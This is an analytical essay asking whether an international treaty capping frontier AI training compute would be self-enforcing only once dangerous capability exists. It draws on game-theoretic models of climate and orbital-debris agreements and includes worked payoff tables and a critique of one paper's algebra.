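# Does a treaty limiting frontier AI training hold only once dangerous capability already exists?

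## The question and the concepts it needs

A treaty limiting frontier AI training would be an agreement among states to cap the computation used to train the most capable AI models. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted versions of one, and they all face a problem of timing. Governments have little reason to give up a valuable technology before anyone has built a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, they have a reason to act, but a cap on new training doesn't remove it. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped prepare, calls a more general version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

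Jain and Rao (2022), in *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management*, model satellite traffic and find that a large enough stock of legacy debris guarantees an equilibrium in which every nation regulates all the satellites serving its market. Under such regulation, a nation loses more by leaving a treaty against runaway debris growth, so the treaty can last without an outside enforcer. If existing AI capability had the same effect, a failure to agree early would matter less than it seems, and a treaty might hold only once dangerous capability had accumulated.

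### What a training treaty would cap

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computing power, occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is essentially a file of numbers. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, or publish it for download. The International AI Safety Report notes that nobody can recall weights after their release.

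Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. "Frontier" training means the largest runs at a given time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. It lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

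*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a concrete example of a cap. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The limit is severe, since Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as it allows. Even DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025 that took far less compute than Grok 4, used four to five times the permitted amount. People could keep using models that already exist.

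That last provision depends on the difference between a flow, which is the amount added during a period, and a stock, which is the amount accumulated by a given date. Harstad's lecture notes on climate treaties, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, define the stock of greenhouse gases as the share of last period's stock that survives plus this period's emissions. When nearly all of the stock survives, a country can stop emitting altogether and still live with almost everything that has accumulated.

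Training is a flow generated by a stock of chips. That stock is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single site could complete more than 20 runs the size of the one behind OpenAI's GPT-4 in one month. A treaty could halt training immediately without removing the chips, the known methods or the weights of finished models.

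### Joining and complying

No world government exists to force states into a treaty or punish them for breaching it, so a treaty has to rest on its members' own interests. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving or breaching it, even without an outside enforcer. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, surveys the game theory of pollution treaties and sets three conditions for stability. Each participant must do better than it would with no cooperation, must not gain by leaving (participation), and must not gain by staying in and violating the terms (compliance).

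Real treaties have trouble with both participation and compliance. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 2001. Members of the convention on trade in endangered species have mostly stayed, but Finus cites a count of more than 300 infractions a year. An AI treaty would have a participation problem if a state refused to sign and openly trained a bigger model, and a compliance problem if a state signed but trained in a hidden data centre. Concern about compliance is why much of the draft by Scher and colleagues deals with verification. They expect every party to want proof that the others have no secret projects.

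Most of the theory concerns participation. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes the usual model, a game in three stages:

1. Each country decides independently whether to join.
2. The members choose their actions together, so as to maximise their combined payoff.
3. The outsiders choose theirs, each for itself.

The treaty is self-enforcing if no outsider wants to change its behaviour, the members don't want to change the obligations they have written, and no country wants to change its decision to join or stay out. The condition on members limits how they can deter a country from leaving. If one leaves, the remaining members will do whatever is then best for them as a group. Potential leavers know this, so they won't believe a threat to do anything else.

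The game assumes that members keep their promises. Barrett defends this assumption by pointing to the custom that treaties bind those who sign them. He thinks repeated games are better suited to studying compliance, but finds that the two approaches correspond closely. Still, passing the three-stage test shows only that states would want to remain members. It doesn't show that they would comply, which is a serious gap when a state might develop the technology in secret.

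### Two games that look alike

Whether states want to stay in a treaty depends on the kind of game they are in. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose how much to abate, meaning how much to cut some harmful activity at their own expense. In Barrett's payoff function without a catastrophe, each country receives *bQ* − *cq*²/2. Here *q* is the country's own abatement, *Q* is total abatement, *b* is the benefit to each country of one more unit, and *c* sets how steeply costs rise. Let *b* and *c* both equal 1, and let each country abate either 1 or 2 units. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

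| | B abates 2 | B abates 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A abates 2** | 2, 2 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A abates 1** | 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Whatever B does, A gets half a point more by abating 1. B faces the same choice, so both abate 1 and get 1.5 points each, when they could have had 2. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection.

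Suppose there is also a catastrophe threshold, a level of the harmful total beyond which everyone suffers a large loss. The countries must abate 4 units in total to avoid crossing it, and each loses 2 if they fall short.

| | B abates 2 | B abates 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A abates 2** | 2, 2 | −1, 0.5 |
| **A abates 1** | 0.5, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If B will abate 2, A should too, since cheating would give it 0.5 instead of 2. If B will abate only 1, the threshold will be missed anyway and A should save its money. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and a treaty helps by giving each side reason to expect the good one. Such reassurance doesn't help in the prisoners' dilemma, because a country that fully trusts its partner still does better by cheating.

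Both tables leave out rivalry by assuming that neither country gains merely because the other falls behind. That assumption is optimistic for debris and even more so for AI. Jain and Rao concede that their results overstate the prospects for cooperation to the extent that nations want to weaken each other's satellite sectors.

### Why the standard treaty stops at about three members

With no threshold, the three-stage game yields a gloomy and rather famous result. Take the same payoff function and 20 countries, a number that Barrett uses with the G-20 in mind. An outsider weighs only its own benefit and abates *b*/*c*, which is 1 unit. In a treaty with *k* members, each weighs the benefit to all *k* of them and abates *k* times as much. The payoffs follow by arithmetic:

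| Members | Total abatement | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 26 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 24 | 25.5 |
| 20 | 400 | 200 | 361.5 |

A member that leaves a treaty of four cuts its own costs from 8 to 0.5, saving 7.5. The other three reduce their abatement from 4 units each to 3, and total abatement drops from 32 to 26, so the leaver loses 6 in benefits. Because the saving exceeds the loss, it leaves. In a treaty of three, the saving and the loss are both 4, so a member has no reason to leave. In general, a member stays only if (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) is zero or less, so a stable treaty has at most three members, regardless of the number of countries or the values of *b* and *c*.

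A treaty with three members raises total abatement from 20 units to 26, while full cooperation would achieve 400. The full treaty would make everyone about ten times better off than no treaty, but it does not hold because a single member could do even better by defecting.

The result dates from the early 1990s. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) obtained similarly discouraging answers from a one-off treaty game and an infinitely repeated one. In a recent literature review, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) report that without extra incentives the seminal models typically produce treaties with two or three members. The maximum is four when benefits and costs are both quadratic.

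The number three is not very reliable. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a linear version of the prisoners' dilemma and finds no fixed number, since three countries are too many for some problems and even 200 are few enough for others. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because Barrett later observed that with linear payoffs, large treaties achieve full cooperation only where it is nearly identical to what countries would have done anyway.

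There are also many large treaties. The average international environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad's notes, probably partly because many of these agreements require little of their members. The few empirical studies Finus could find suggested that countries under such agreements reduce pollution about as much as they would have out of self-interest alone.

Some later models produce large coalitions that have real effects, without any threat of catastrophe. In Harstad's own model, countries sign agreements that last several periods and fix emissions but not investment in clean technology. If one country stays out, the rest have good reason to sign only a short agreement and wait for it to come back. Short agreements discourage investment, and the prospect of that keeps countries in. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*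 (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) assumes that members cooperate only partially, and finds that membership can be large and can grow over time. So the small coalition is best taken as a benchmark for what happens when nothing else alters the incentives. A threshold is one of several things that could alter them.

### Three readings of "only"

The claim that a training treaty holds only once dangerous capability exists can mean several things.

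Taken literally, the claim is that the stock of accumulated capability is necessary, so no training treaty can enforce itself without it. One treaty that lasted without such a stock would refute this. People may instead mean that the stock is sufficient, so that a treaty will hold once enough capability has accumulated. A large stock with no treaty, or with one that broke down, would refute that reading. The weakest reading is that, other things equal, a larger stock makes a treaty easier to sustain, though the effect may be small and other forces may outweigh it. No single case can settle this last reading. Testing it requires comparing cases, or using a model to see how the incentive to leave the treaty changes with the stock.

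The orbital result doesn't support the literal reading even for orbits. Jain and Rao describe their condition on the debris stock as "sufficient but not necessary" for national regulation, which then makes a treaty easier to sustain. The treaty must also meet conditions on the damage from catastrophe and the cost of abatement. A larger debris stock also works against a treaty, because it raises the amount of abatement needed to stay below the threshold.

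An existing stock affects countries' incentives only if it changes the value of the next unit of restraint, for instance by bringing a threshold closer. In Harstad's model, each extra unit of pollution does the same harm however much is already there, so countries have the same incentives to join or defect whether the atmosphere is clean or heavily polluted.

The choice between readings matters because a government that believes the stock is necessary will see little point in negotiating now and, if it is wrong, may miss its best opportunity. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, but they warn that delay makes it more likely that AI chips will spread, that their supply chain will loosen, or that AI systems will begin to speed up AI research. Some developments of this kind would make reliable monitoring impossible.

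## How a known threshold can make a treaty self-enforcing

In the standard model, a treaty stops at three members because the harm it deals with grows smoothly. Barrett's 2013 paper changes only this feature, making the harm jump at a threshold whose location every country knows. A treaty among all 20 countries can then be self-enforcing. The model has no accumulated stock, so it is a good test of whether a treaty needs one.

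### When restraint pays, and for whom

There are *N* identical countries. The abatement levels *q* and *Q*, the benefit *b* and the cost parameter *c* are the same as before. Barrett calls the harm behind *b* "gradual" climate change. He adds a required total, *Q̄*, and a catastrophe loss, *X*, which every country suffers if the total falls short. Each country receives:

- *bQ* − *cq*²/2 if *Q* is at least *Q̄*
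- *bQ* − *cq*²/2 − *X* if *Q* is less than *Q̄*

The model squeezes perhaps a century of decisions into a single period, so *X* has to cover the damage that arrives later as well.

Suppose first that the countries act as one. If they ignored the threshold, the best level for each would be *bN*/*c*. Barrett assumes that the threshold demands more than this, so each must go further, to *Q̄*/*N*. Because costs are quadratic, going past the best level by a distance *d* costs each country (*c*/2)*d*². The effort is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would be at least that bad:

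*X* ≥ (*c*/2)(*Q̄*/*N* − *bN*/*c*)²

A country acting for itself faces a steeper climb. It ignores the benefit to everyone else, so its own best level is only *b*/*c*, and *Q̄*/*N* is further away. If all the others do their share, and the total will fall short without this country's share, it will contribute as long as:

*X* ≥ (*c*/2)(*Q̄*/*N* − *b*/*c*)²

When this condition holds, avoiding catastrophe is an equilibrium. Barrett prints both conditions in a longer form, which reduces to these squares.

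His example has 20 countries, with *b* and *c* equal to 1 and a required total of 600 units, or 30 per country. The best level for the group is 20 units each, so meeting the threshold takes 10 more per country, at a cost of 50 each. A country acting alone would choose 1 unit, so meeting the threshold takes 29 more, at a cost of 420.5. If the catastrophe would cost each country less than 50, avoiding it isn't worthwhile. If it would cost each more than 420.5, the countries are in a coordination game. Between those figures, they are in a prisoners' dilemma.

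That middle range exists only because abatement also has gradual benefits. With *b* at zero, both bounds would be 450. Raising *b* to 1 lowers the bound for the group to 50, because 20 countries share the benefit of each unit, but lowers the bound for a single country only to 420.5. Many more catastrophes are then worth avoiding for the group, but a single country has only slightly more reason to do its part. Barrett finds the result surprising and explains that gradual benefits increase a country's incentive to deviate. His own condition doesn't quite support this explanation, since the fall in the bound for a single country means that its incentive to deviate shrinks slightly.

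Countries don't need to know exactly how bad the catastrophe would be. If they are neutral about risk, they can replace *X* with the expected loss and the results still hold. Barrett's example is the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000. People knew the date but not how much damage to expect. The results usually don't hold, however, when countries are uncertain where the threshold is.

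### Why leaving the treaty backfires

Let *X* be 500. If all 20 countries abate 30 units, each gets 150. If one drops to 1 unit while the rest stay at 30, it saves 449.5 in costs but loses 29 in gradual benefits and 500 in the catastrophe, leaving it with 70.5. Without a threshold, one of the same 20 countries could raise its payoff from 200 to 361.5 by leaving the full treaty.

A country that leaves openly does slightly worse still, because the others can respond. The 19 remaining members work out the most the leaver would abate if its effort were all that was still needed to prevent the catastrophe. That maximum is *b*/*c* + √(2*X*/*c*), or about 32.6 units here, so they abate 567.4 units between them and leave the rest to the leaver. Each of the 19 now abates 29.9 units instead of 30, while the leaver abates 32.6, an outcome Barrett calls "the opposite of free riding". The leaver's payoff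 is about 68, less than half of what it had as a member.

The remaining members are doing what is best for them, as the three-stage game requires, so they don't need to make a threat they would later regret. The member that left takes on the burden because letting the catastrophe happen would be worse for it.

A known threshold makes the treaty self-enforcing only if the most a country would do alone is at least as much as its share under the treaty. With *X* at 300, the most it would do alone is about 25.5 units. If it leaves, the others still find it worthwhile to cover the rest, at about 30.2 units each, and the leaver's payoff rises from 150 to 275. Every member has the same incentive to leave, so the full treaty collapses. The condition for a country to stay in the treaty is algebraically the same as the condition for avoiding catastrophe to be an equilibrium. Barrett shows that when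 this condition holds, the best self-enforcing agreement includes everyone. Smaller groups can sometimes avoid catastrophe too, but at a higher total cost.

This result also partly solves the compliance problem, because the country that secretly cut its abatement to 1 unit ended up worse off even though nobody caught it. In lecture slides on the same theory, Barrett says that in the coordination game "enforcement is provided by Mother Nature". Other treaties must include their own means of enforcement, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did with trade restrictions.

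This enforcement may be weaker in practice because the model assumes that members choose together and commit themselves before any outsider moves. Barrett acknowledges the importance of this assumption, which ensures that countries reach the good equilibrium. In the bad equilibrium, which still exists, each of the 20 countries abates only 1 unit and gets −480.5. No country can do better alone because it would have to supply the missing 581 units itself.

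The treaty also sets the required total exactly at the threshold. Suppose negotiators asked for 33 units each, 660 in all, to leave a safety margin of 60. One country could then drop to 1 unit without causing a catastrophe, because the total would still be 628. Its payoff would rise from 115.5 to 627.5. If the margin is large enough to absorb one country's breach, the threat of catastrophe no longer deters that breach, so the treaty would need some other means of enforcement. A limit on AI training would probably include a margin, since nobody would want a single extra training run to be enough to cause disaster.

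### Adding a stock

Barrett measures countries' abatement against business as usual, meaning what they would emit if they did nothing. He notes that cumulative emissions can be tied directly to temperature, which makes it easy to add a stock of emissions to his model. Barrett doesn't do this, so the calculation that follows is an original extension.

Let *S* be the part of an old stock that survives, *E* the amount countries would add to it without restraint, and *T* the level at which catastrophe begins. If the countries abate *Q*, they stay safe as long as *S* + *E* − *Q* is no more than *T*, so they need to abate *Q̄* = *S* + *E* − *T*. Each surviving unit of old stock raises the required abatement by one unit. Suppose that with no old stock the countries would need to abate 500 units, and keep *N*, *b* and *c* as before.

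| Old stock | Required abatement | Share per country | Worth avoiding if *X* is at least | Treaty holds if *X* is at least | With *X* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 25 | 12.5 | 288 | holds |
| 100 | 600 | 30 | 50 | 420.5 | holds |
| 300 | 800 | 40 | 200 | 760.5 | fails |

With a catastrophe loss of 500, the treaty is self-enforcing until the required total reaches about 652 units, at an old stock of 152. Beyond that point, a country's share exceeds the 32.6 units it would do alone, so it gains by leaving. Avoiding the catastrophe remains worthwhile for the group up to about 1,032 units. When a larger stock pushes the required total between 652 and 1,032, countries would therefore still like to avoid the catastrophe but can no longer do so by coordinating.

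The treaty in the top row is self-enforcing even with no old stock. In this model, then, a stock isn't necessary, and adding one makes the treaty harder to keep. Barrett names orbital debris as a natural application of his theory. Without further changes, the theory would imply that old debris makes a treaty less likely to succeed, because it uses up room below the threshold.

Even when the full treaty fails as a coordination device, the remaining members may be able to deter a departure by threatening to give up on the threshold, provided that giving up would be their best response. A more demanding threshold makes this threat more credible. Barrett finds that the threat works for no value of the loss *X* when the required total is 600. When the total is 4,000, it works only for losses between 16,361.5 and 16,371.5, within a range of 16,200 to 19,800.5, and a government could hardly base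 a policy on an interval that narrow. When *X* is 500, the threat never works, whatever the size of the stock.

A stock might also make the catastrophe worse, and a larger *X* helps the treaty. The table shows how much worse it would need to be. Going from no stock to 300 units raises the required abatement by 60 percent, while the smallest loss that holds the treaty together rises by a factor of 2.6. Anyone who argues that accumulated capability helps a treaty needs to identify a large effect other than the change in required restraint.

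At the other extreme, the threshold may be so far off that countries would avoid it without a treaty. The 20 countries abate 20 units between them out of self-interest, so they need no treaty if the required total is 20 or less. The ordinary three-member treaty would reach 26. Between 26 and 400 units, the threshold can get countries to do more than that treaty would, though Barrett points out that they would still do less than full cooperation against gradual harm calls for. In this range, a growing stock raises the amount of restraint that a self-enforcing treaty can deliver, but this is a poor reason to want the stock, because it works by making more restraint necessary.

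### When the brink is still far away

Because Barrett treats a century as one decision, the countries in his model face the whole loss from crossing the threshold when they choose. Maggi and Staiger (2022), in *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, call his model "effectively static" and build one in which time passes and the stock matters a great deal.

Each period in their model is a generation, which inherits the carbon stock left by its predecessors, less a fraction that nature removes, and adds its own emissions. In the basic version, people care only about their own lifetimes. While the stock is well below the threshold, each country emits until the benefit of one more unit equals the damage that unit does to the country itself. It ignores the approaching catastrophe, which will fall on a later generation. The stock grows and life gets worse with each generation,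 until one finds that emitting as usual would cross the threshold in its own lifetime. That generation immediately cuts emissions to the amount nature can absorb, and its successors do the same, so the stock stays at the threshold forever.

During the long approach to the threshold, a treaty has to overcome a prisoners' dilemma, with the usual problems of participation and enforcement. Once the stock is close to the threshold, countries face at most a coordination problem and may manage without a treaty at all. If this is the right model, something close to the claim about timing is true, because restraint is self-enforcing only at that later stage.

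The generation at the brink suffers a sudden drop in living standards, and its descendants never regain what earlier generations had. Avoiding catastrophe also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that crossing the threshold destroys everything, so the loss is infinite and countries never give up, however large the stock. In the extension of Barrett's model, a finite loss of 500 was enough only up to 652 units. The second assumption is that all countries reach the brink together. When Maggi and Staiger let the threshold differ even slightly between countries, the most exposed countries face their crises alone, and some collapse while the rest go on emitting.

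If countries care about their descendants, a threshold can affect their emissions before they reach it, though the effect may go either way. A country that expects everyone to share the burden once the threshold is close has less reason to limit its emissions now. But other countries may foresee this and keep emissions down so that the world never gets that close.

So the two models differ on whether a treaty needs a stock largely because they make different assumptions about who will be around for the catastrophe. A training treaty seems closer to Barrett's case on this point. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, it will rise about 600-fold during a four-year term of government. A threshold in AI capability, if there is one and governments know where it is, could go from remote to immediate while the same people are in office. They wouldn't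 need to care about later generations to take it into account, though they would need to look a few years ahead.

A story in one of Barrett's footnotes shows how a stock could help even without a change of generations. Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on nuclear strategy, told him by email about an old speculation that the atmosphere might withstand only so many nuclear explosions before one set the whole globe alight. Schelling thought that if anyone could establish the limit with certainty, it would be a great idea to set off enough explosions to get close to it, because then nobody would dare to use a nuclear weapon.

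The idea makes sense because a country gives up about as much by refraining from a nuclear attack however near the limit is. As the limit gets nearer, only the consequence of a single breach changes, from tolerable to fatal for everyone, including the attacker. In Barrett's main model, a single breach is already fatal because the treaty aims exactly at the threshold, so a larger stock only increases what countries must give up to comply. Whether existing AI capability would help a training treaty therefore depends partly on whether it does more to make a single prohibited run decisive or to increase what countries give up by holding back.

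### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments have tested the coordination game with real people, with mixed results. In the best-known, from 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave six players €40 each. As Barrett describes it, the game lasted ten rounds, and in each round every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without communicating with the others. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it didn't, each player had a 90 percent chance of losing all of it.

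If every player contributes €2 each round, each keeps €20 for certain. If no one contributes, each keeps an average of €4. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the first is plainly better, yet only five of the ten groups of students reached the target.

Barrett thinks the main reason is "almost surely" that the players couldn't talk, let alone sign a treaty. He works out what a treaty would have done, assuming a single round in which players can give any amount. If all six join, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one leaves, the other five pay €16.80 each, or €84 in total, because they know the leaver will then pay the missing €36 to keep its last €4. Leaving therefore cuts a player's payoff from €20 to €4, so nobody leaves.

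Later experiments support his view in part. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran a similar game with 240 students and a 50 percent chance of loss. That made cooperation less attractive, since a player would end with €20 if all did their share and could expect €17 if nobody contributed after the opening rounds. In some groups, players could make non-binding announcements, twice during the game, of how much they meant to give. Among groups whose players started equal, five of ten succeeded without announcements and seven of ten with them. Among groups with rich and poor players, success rose from two of ten to six of ten. The samples are small, but players mostly kept to their announcements, and the groups that kept to them most closely were more likely to succeed.

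Communication helps less as the group grows. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) let some of their groups in China answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target. The chance of loss was again 50 percent.

| Players in the group | Success without communication | Success with communication |
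|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | over 60% |
| 11 | about 10% | about 20% |

Two repeats of the experiment, one of them with volunteers from 33 countries, gave nearly the same success rates. Groups that could communicate kept contributing after they had fallen behind, while silent groups tended to give up. Still, about four in five of the largest groups failed even with communication. Barrett's theory sets no such limit on group size, because only each country's share matters in it. A treaty that depended mainly on the United States and China, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would at least start with a small group, where cooperation is easier.

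Silence can't fully explain the original failures, though. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the game with the same rules and 90 percent risk at a fair in Barcelona. Their players were members of the public aged 11 to 73, and every group reached the target. These groups paid in more than their share early on and eased off once they had secured the target, whereas Milinski's groups fell behind schedule and the successful ones caught up in the last rounds. The game has two equilibria, and which one a group reaches seems to depend heavily on what players expect of one another at the start, which the rules don't determine.

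Very few of these experiments examine the effect of an inherited stock. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies, 67 of which used threshold games. Of the 165, only 17 allowed communication, and 148 began from a neutral point with no existing level of cooperation. A handful gave players a bad start, for instance by varying the quality of the atmosphere they inherited or by having them move out of polluting industries, with mixed effects on cooperation.

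## What legacy debris does in the orbital treaty model

In Barrett's model, an old stock uses up room below the threshold and makes a treaty harder to keep. Jain and Rao reach a more hopeful conclusion about orbital debris. In their model, legacy debris leads to national rules, which support a treaty.

The algebra does not support Jain and Rao's claim about national rules. In their model as written, the amount of legacy debris has no effect on how strictly nations want to regulate. Their claim that national rules help a treaty partly holds up. They last revised the paper in September 2022, and in May 2025 EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed no journal version that might have corrected the error.

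### From legacy debris to national rules

The model starts with a count of debris:

*D* = *dS* + *D*₀ − *Q*

*S* now stands for the number of satellites, and *d* for the debris each one produces over its life. *D*₀ is legacy debris, and *Q* is abatement, which means preventing new debris or removing old debris. When the amount of debris is *D*, a satellite survives with probability 1 − *kD*, so each extra unit of debris raises the risk of losing it by *k*. If *D* passes a threshold, *D̄*, collisions begin to create debris faster than it falls out of orbit. This runaway growth is called Kessler syndrome, and every nation loses *X* if it happens.

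The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from claiming part of an orbit or keeping others out. Operators therefore keep launching until their profits fall to zero, a situation known as open access. In the model, the operator of fleet *i* earns revenue from its surviving satellites and pays *mᵢSᵢ*² to launch and run the fleet, where *mᵢ* reflects how expensive that is in the operator's home country.

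Nations can still keep an operator out of their markets. In the Resources for the Future podcast interview *Governing the Satellites That Orbit Earth with Akhil Rao*, Rao describes a patchy system in which regulators can refuse an operator a launch licence or the right to use radio spectrum. Jain and Rao point out that market access gives governments more control over satellites than over fishing. A boat can fly another country's flag and sell its catch at the world price, but a customer usually can't resell a satellite service.

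The model represents every such rule as a tax between 0 and 1, equal to the share of a fleet's service that the rule keeps out of the market. A tax of 1 is a ban. When one nation taxes a fleet, that fleet shrinks and others grow, but by less, so the total number of satellites falls. Each nation sets its taxes to maximize the value of satellite service in its own market. A tax gives the nation a cleaner orbit but less service from the taxed fleet.

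According to Proposition 4 in the paper, with enough legacy debris there is an equilibrium in which every nation taxes every fleet, including its own. More debris destroys more satellites, so a nation should have more to gain from reducing the risk. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so nations might regulate even with little debris in orbit.

### Why legacy debris cancels out

The check that follows is original. Let *aᵢ* be the price that fleet *i* can earn per satellite, added up over all markets after taxes. With zero profits, revenue of (1 − *kD*)*aᵢSᵢ* equals a cost of *mᵢSᵢ*², so the fleet has (1 − *kD*)*aᵢ*/*mᵢ* satellites. Let *R* be the sum of *aᵢ*/*mᵢ* over all fleets, which is the number of satellites operators would launch if every one survived. Then *S* = (1 − *kD*)*R*, and putting this into the debris equation gives the survival rate:

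1 − *kD* = *z*/(1 + *kdR*), where *z* = 1 − *k*(*D*₀ − *Q*)

Legacy debris enters the model only through *z*. The survival rate is proportional to *z*, and so is the size of every fleet, because operators launch fewer satellites into a more dangerous orbit. A nation's benefit depends on the survival rate multiplied by the size of the fleets serving it, so it is proportional to *z*². This factor is the same whatever taxes nations choose, so legacy debris does not change which tax is best.

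In this model, legacy debris has two effects that cancel exactly. It makes each satellite more likely to be hit, as the intuition behind Proposition 4 suggests, and it leaves fewer satellites to protect.

The table assumes two nations with one fleet each, every price and cost parameter equal to 1, *kd* equal to 0.1 and *Q* equal to zero. The first column gives *kD*₀, the share of satellites that legacy debris would destroy by itself. The last column shows how a nation's benefit changes if, starting from no taxes, it puts a tax of 0.01 on one fleet.

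| Legacy debris, *kD*₀ | Survival rate | Satellites launched | Benefit to each nation | Effect of a small tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 2.86 | 2.04 | −0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.357 | 1.43 | 0.51 | −0.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.071 | 0.29 | 0.02 | −0.6% |

Legacy debris ruins the satellite business without giving either nation a reason to regulate it. The best tax is zero in every row.

The paper gets a different answer because of what looks like a slip in its Condition 32, which compares the gain from a cleaner orbit with the loss of service. Both sides should be divided once by the total number of satellites, but the printed condition divides the gain twice. As a result, when legacy debris builds up, the printed gain stays constant, at 0.018 in the example, while the loss shrinks towards zero, falling from 0.485 in the first row to 0.048 in the third. The loss drops below 0.018 once *kD*₀ passes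 about 0.96, and the condition then appears to hold. With the missing factor restored, the gain shrinks along with the loss and is always about a tenth of it.

The same problem arises with other numbers. If a nation slightly eases its tax on the fleet it taxes least, the nation's service rises, before any change in collisions, at a proportional rate of at least 2*p*/(*mR*), where *m* is that fleet's cost parameter and *p* is the price in the nation's market. The extra debris lowers that rate by 2*kdp*/(*m*(1 + *kdR*)), which is always less than the gain, so the nation keeps gaining until the tax is zero. The model as written therefore has no equilibrium in which every nation taxes every fleet, at any level of legacy debris. A nation may still gain by banning a foreign fleet if active satellites crowd the orbit badly enough, but legacy debris doesn't affect that choice either.

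### What could give the stock a role

The model assumes that taxes raise no money. This suits rules such as design standards, but a government could instead charge a fee. If a nation counts the taxed share of service as revenue, its benefit is proportional to *z*²*R*/(1 + *kdR*)², and it gains from a tax whenever *kdR* is greater than 1. Nations may then want to tax every fleet, which would make half of Proposition 4 hold. But the incentive comes from crowding by active satellites, and legacy debris still cancels out.

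Legacy debris stops cancelling out if damage also accelerates, so that each unit of debris does more harm than the one before. If the survival rate is 1 − (*kD*)², *kd* is raised to 0.2 and the example's other numbers stay the same, nations that count the revenue start to gain from taxes once *kD*₀ passes about 0.14. With the original steady damage and the same *kd*, no amount of legacy debris would be enough. Both accelerating damage and revenue are needed, because without revenue a nation still does best to leave its least-taxed fleet alone, however sharply damage accelerates.

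Acceleration is plausible in orbit because the expected collision rate in a band of altitude rises roughly with the square of the number of objects there (Turyshev 2026, *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit*), and collisions create more objects. The eventual amount of debris could therefore grow faster than the legacy stock that started the process. The equation for *D* leaves out this acceleration below the threshold and adds all of it at the threshold.

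Nations could also take the threshold into account when they set taxes, but Jain and Rao assume that a nation acting alone doesn't count the catastrophe. If it did, legacy debris could bring the threshold close enough for a tax to prevent a crossing. This would work only with a moderate amount of legacy debris, because with little of it no tax is needed to stay below the threshold, and with enough of it the total would exceed the threshold even if every satellite were grounded.

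In *The Economics of Orbit Use*, Rao and Rondina (2025) model launches and debris over time. According to the literature summary in *Averting 'Gravity'* (2026), they find that Kessler syndrome can occur under open access, and even when operators bear the cost of the collision risk they impose on others.

The condition about acceleration is the one to carry over to a training treaty. Existing AI capability must make the next large training run more harmful to the government that permits it, by enough to outweigh what that government would give up by refusing. Harm that existing capability has already done, however great, is not enough by itself.

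### Whether national rules help a treaty

If nations do regulate, a treaty has to supply *Q̄*, the abatement needed to keep debris at the threshold. Jain and Rao give each nation a payoff of *b*(*Q*) − *cq*²/2, minus *X* if total abatement falls short of *Q̄*. Here *b*(*Q*) equals *α* − *βQ*, and *q* and *c* mean the same as in Barrett's model.

Proposition 5 finds two equilibria. In one, nobody abates. In the other, each of the *N* nations supplies *Q̄*/*N*, and this one exists if:

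*X* ≥ *β*(*Q̄*/*N*) + (*c*/2)(*Q̄*/*N*)²

Proposition 6 describes the treaty. Its members respond to a departure as they do in Barrett's model, and leaving is a punishment if:

*Q̄*/*N* < (√(*β*² + 2*cX*) − *β*)/*c*

These two conditions are the same inequality, although Jain and Rao present them as separate ways to secure full participation. Solving the first for *Q̄*/*N* gives the second, except in the borderline case where the two sides are equal. The matching conditions in Barrett's model are also the same inequality as each other.

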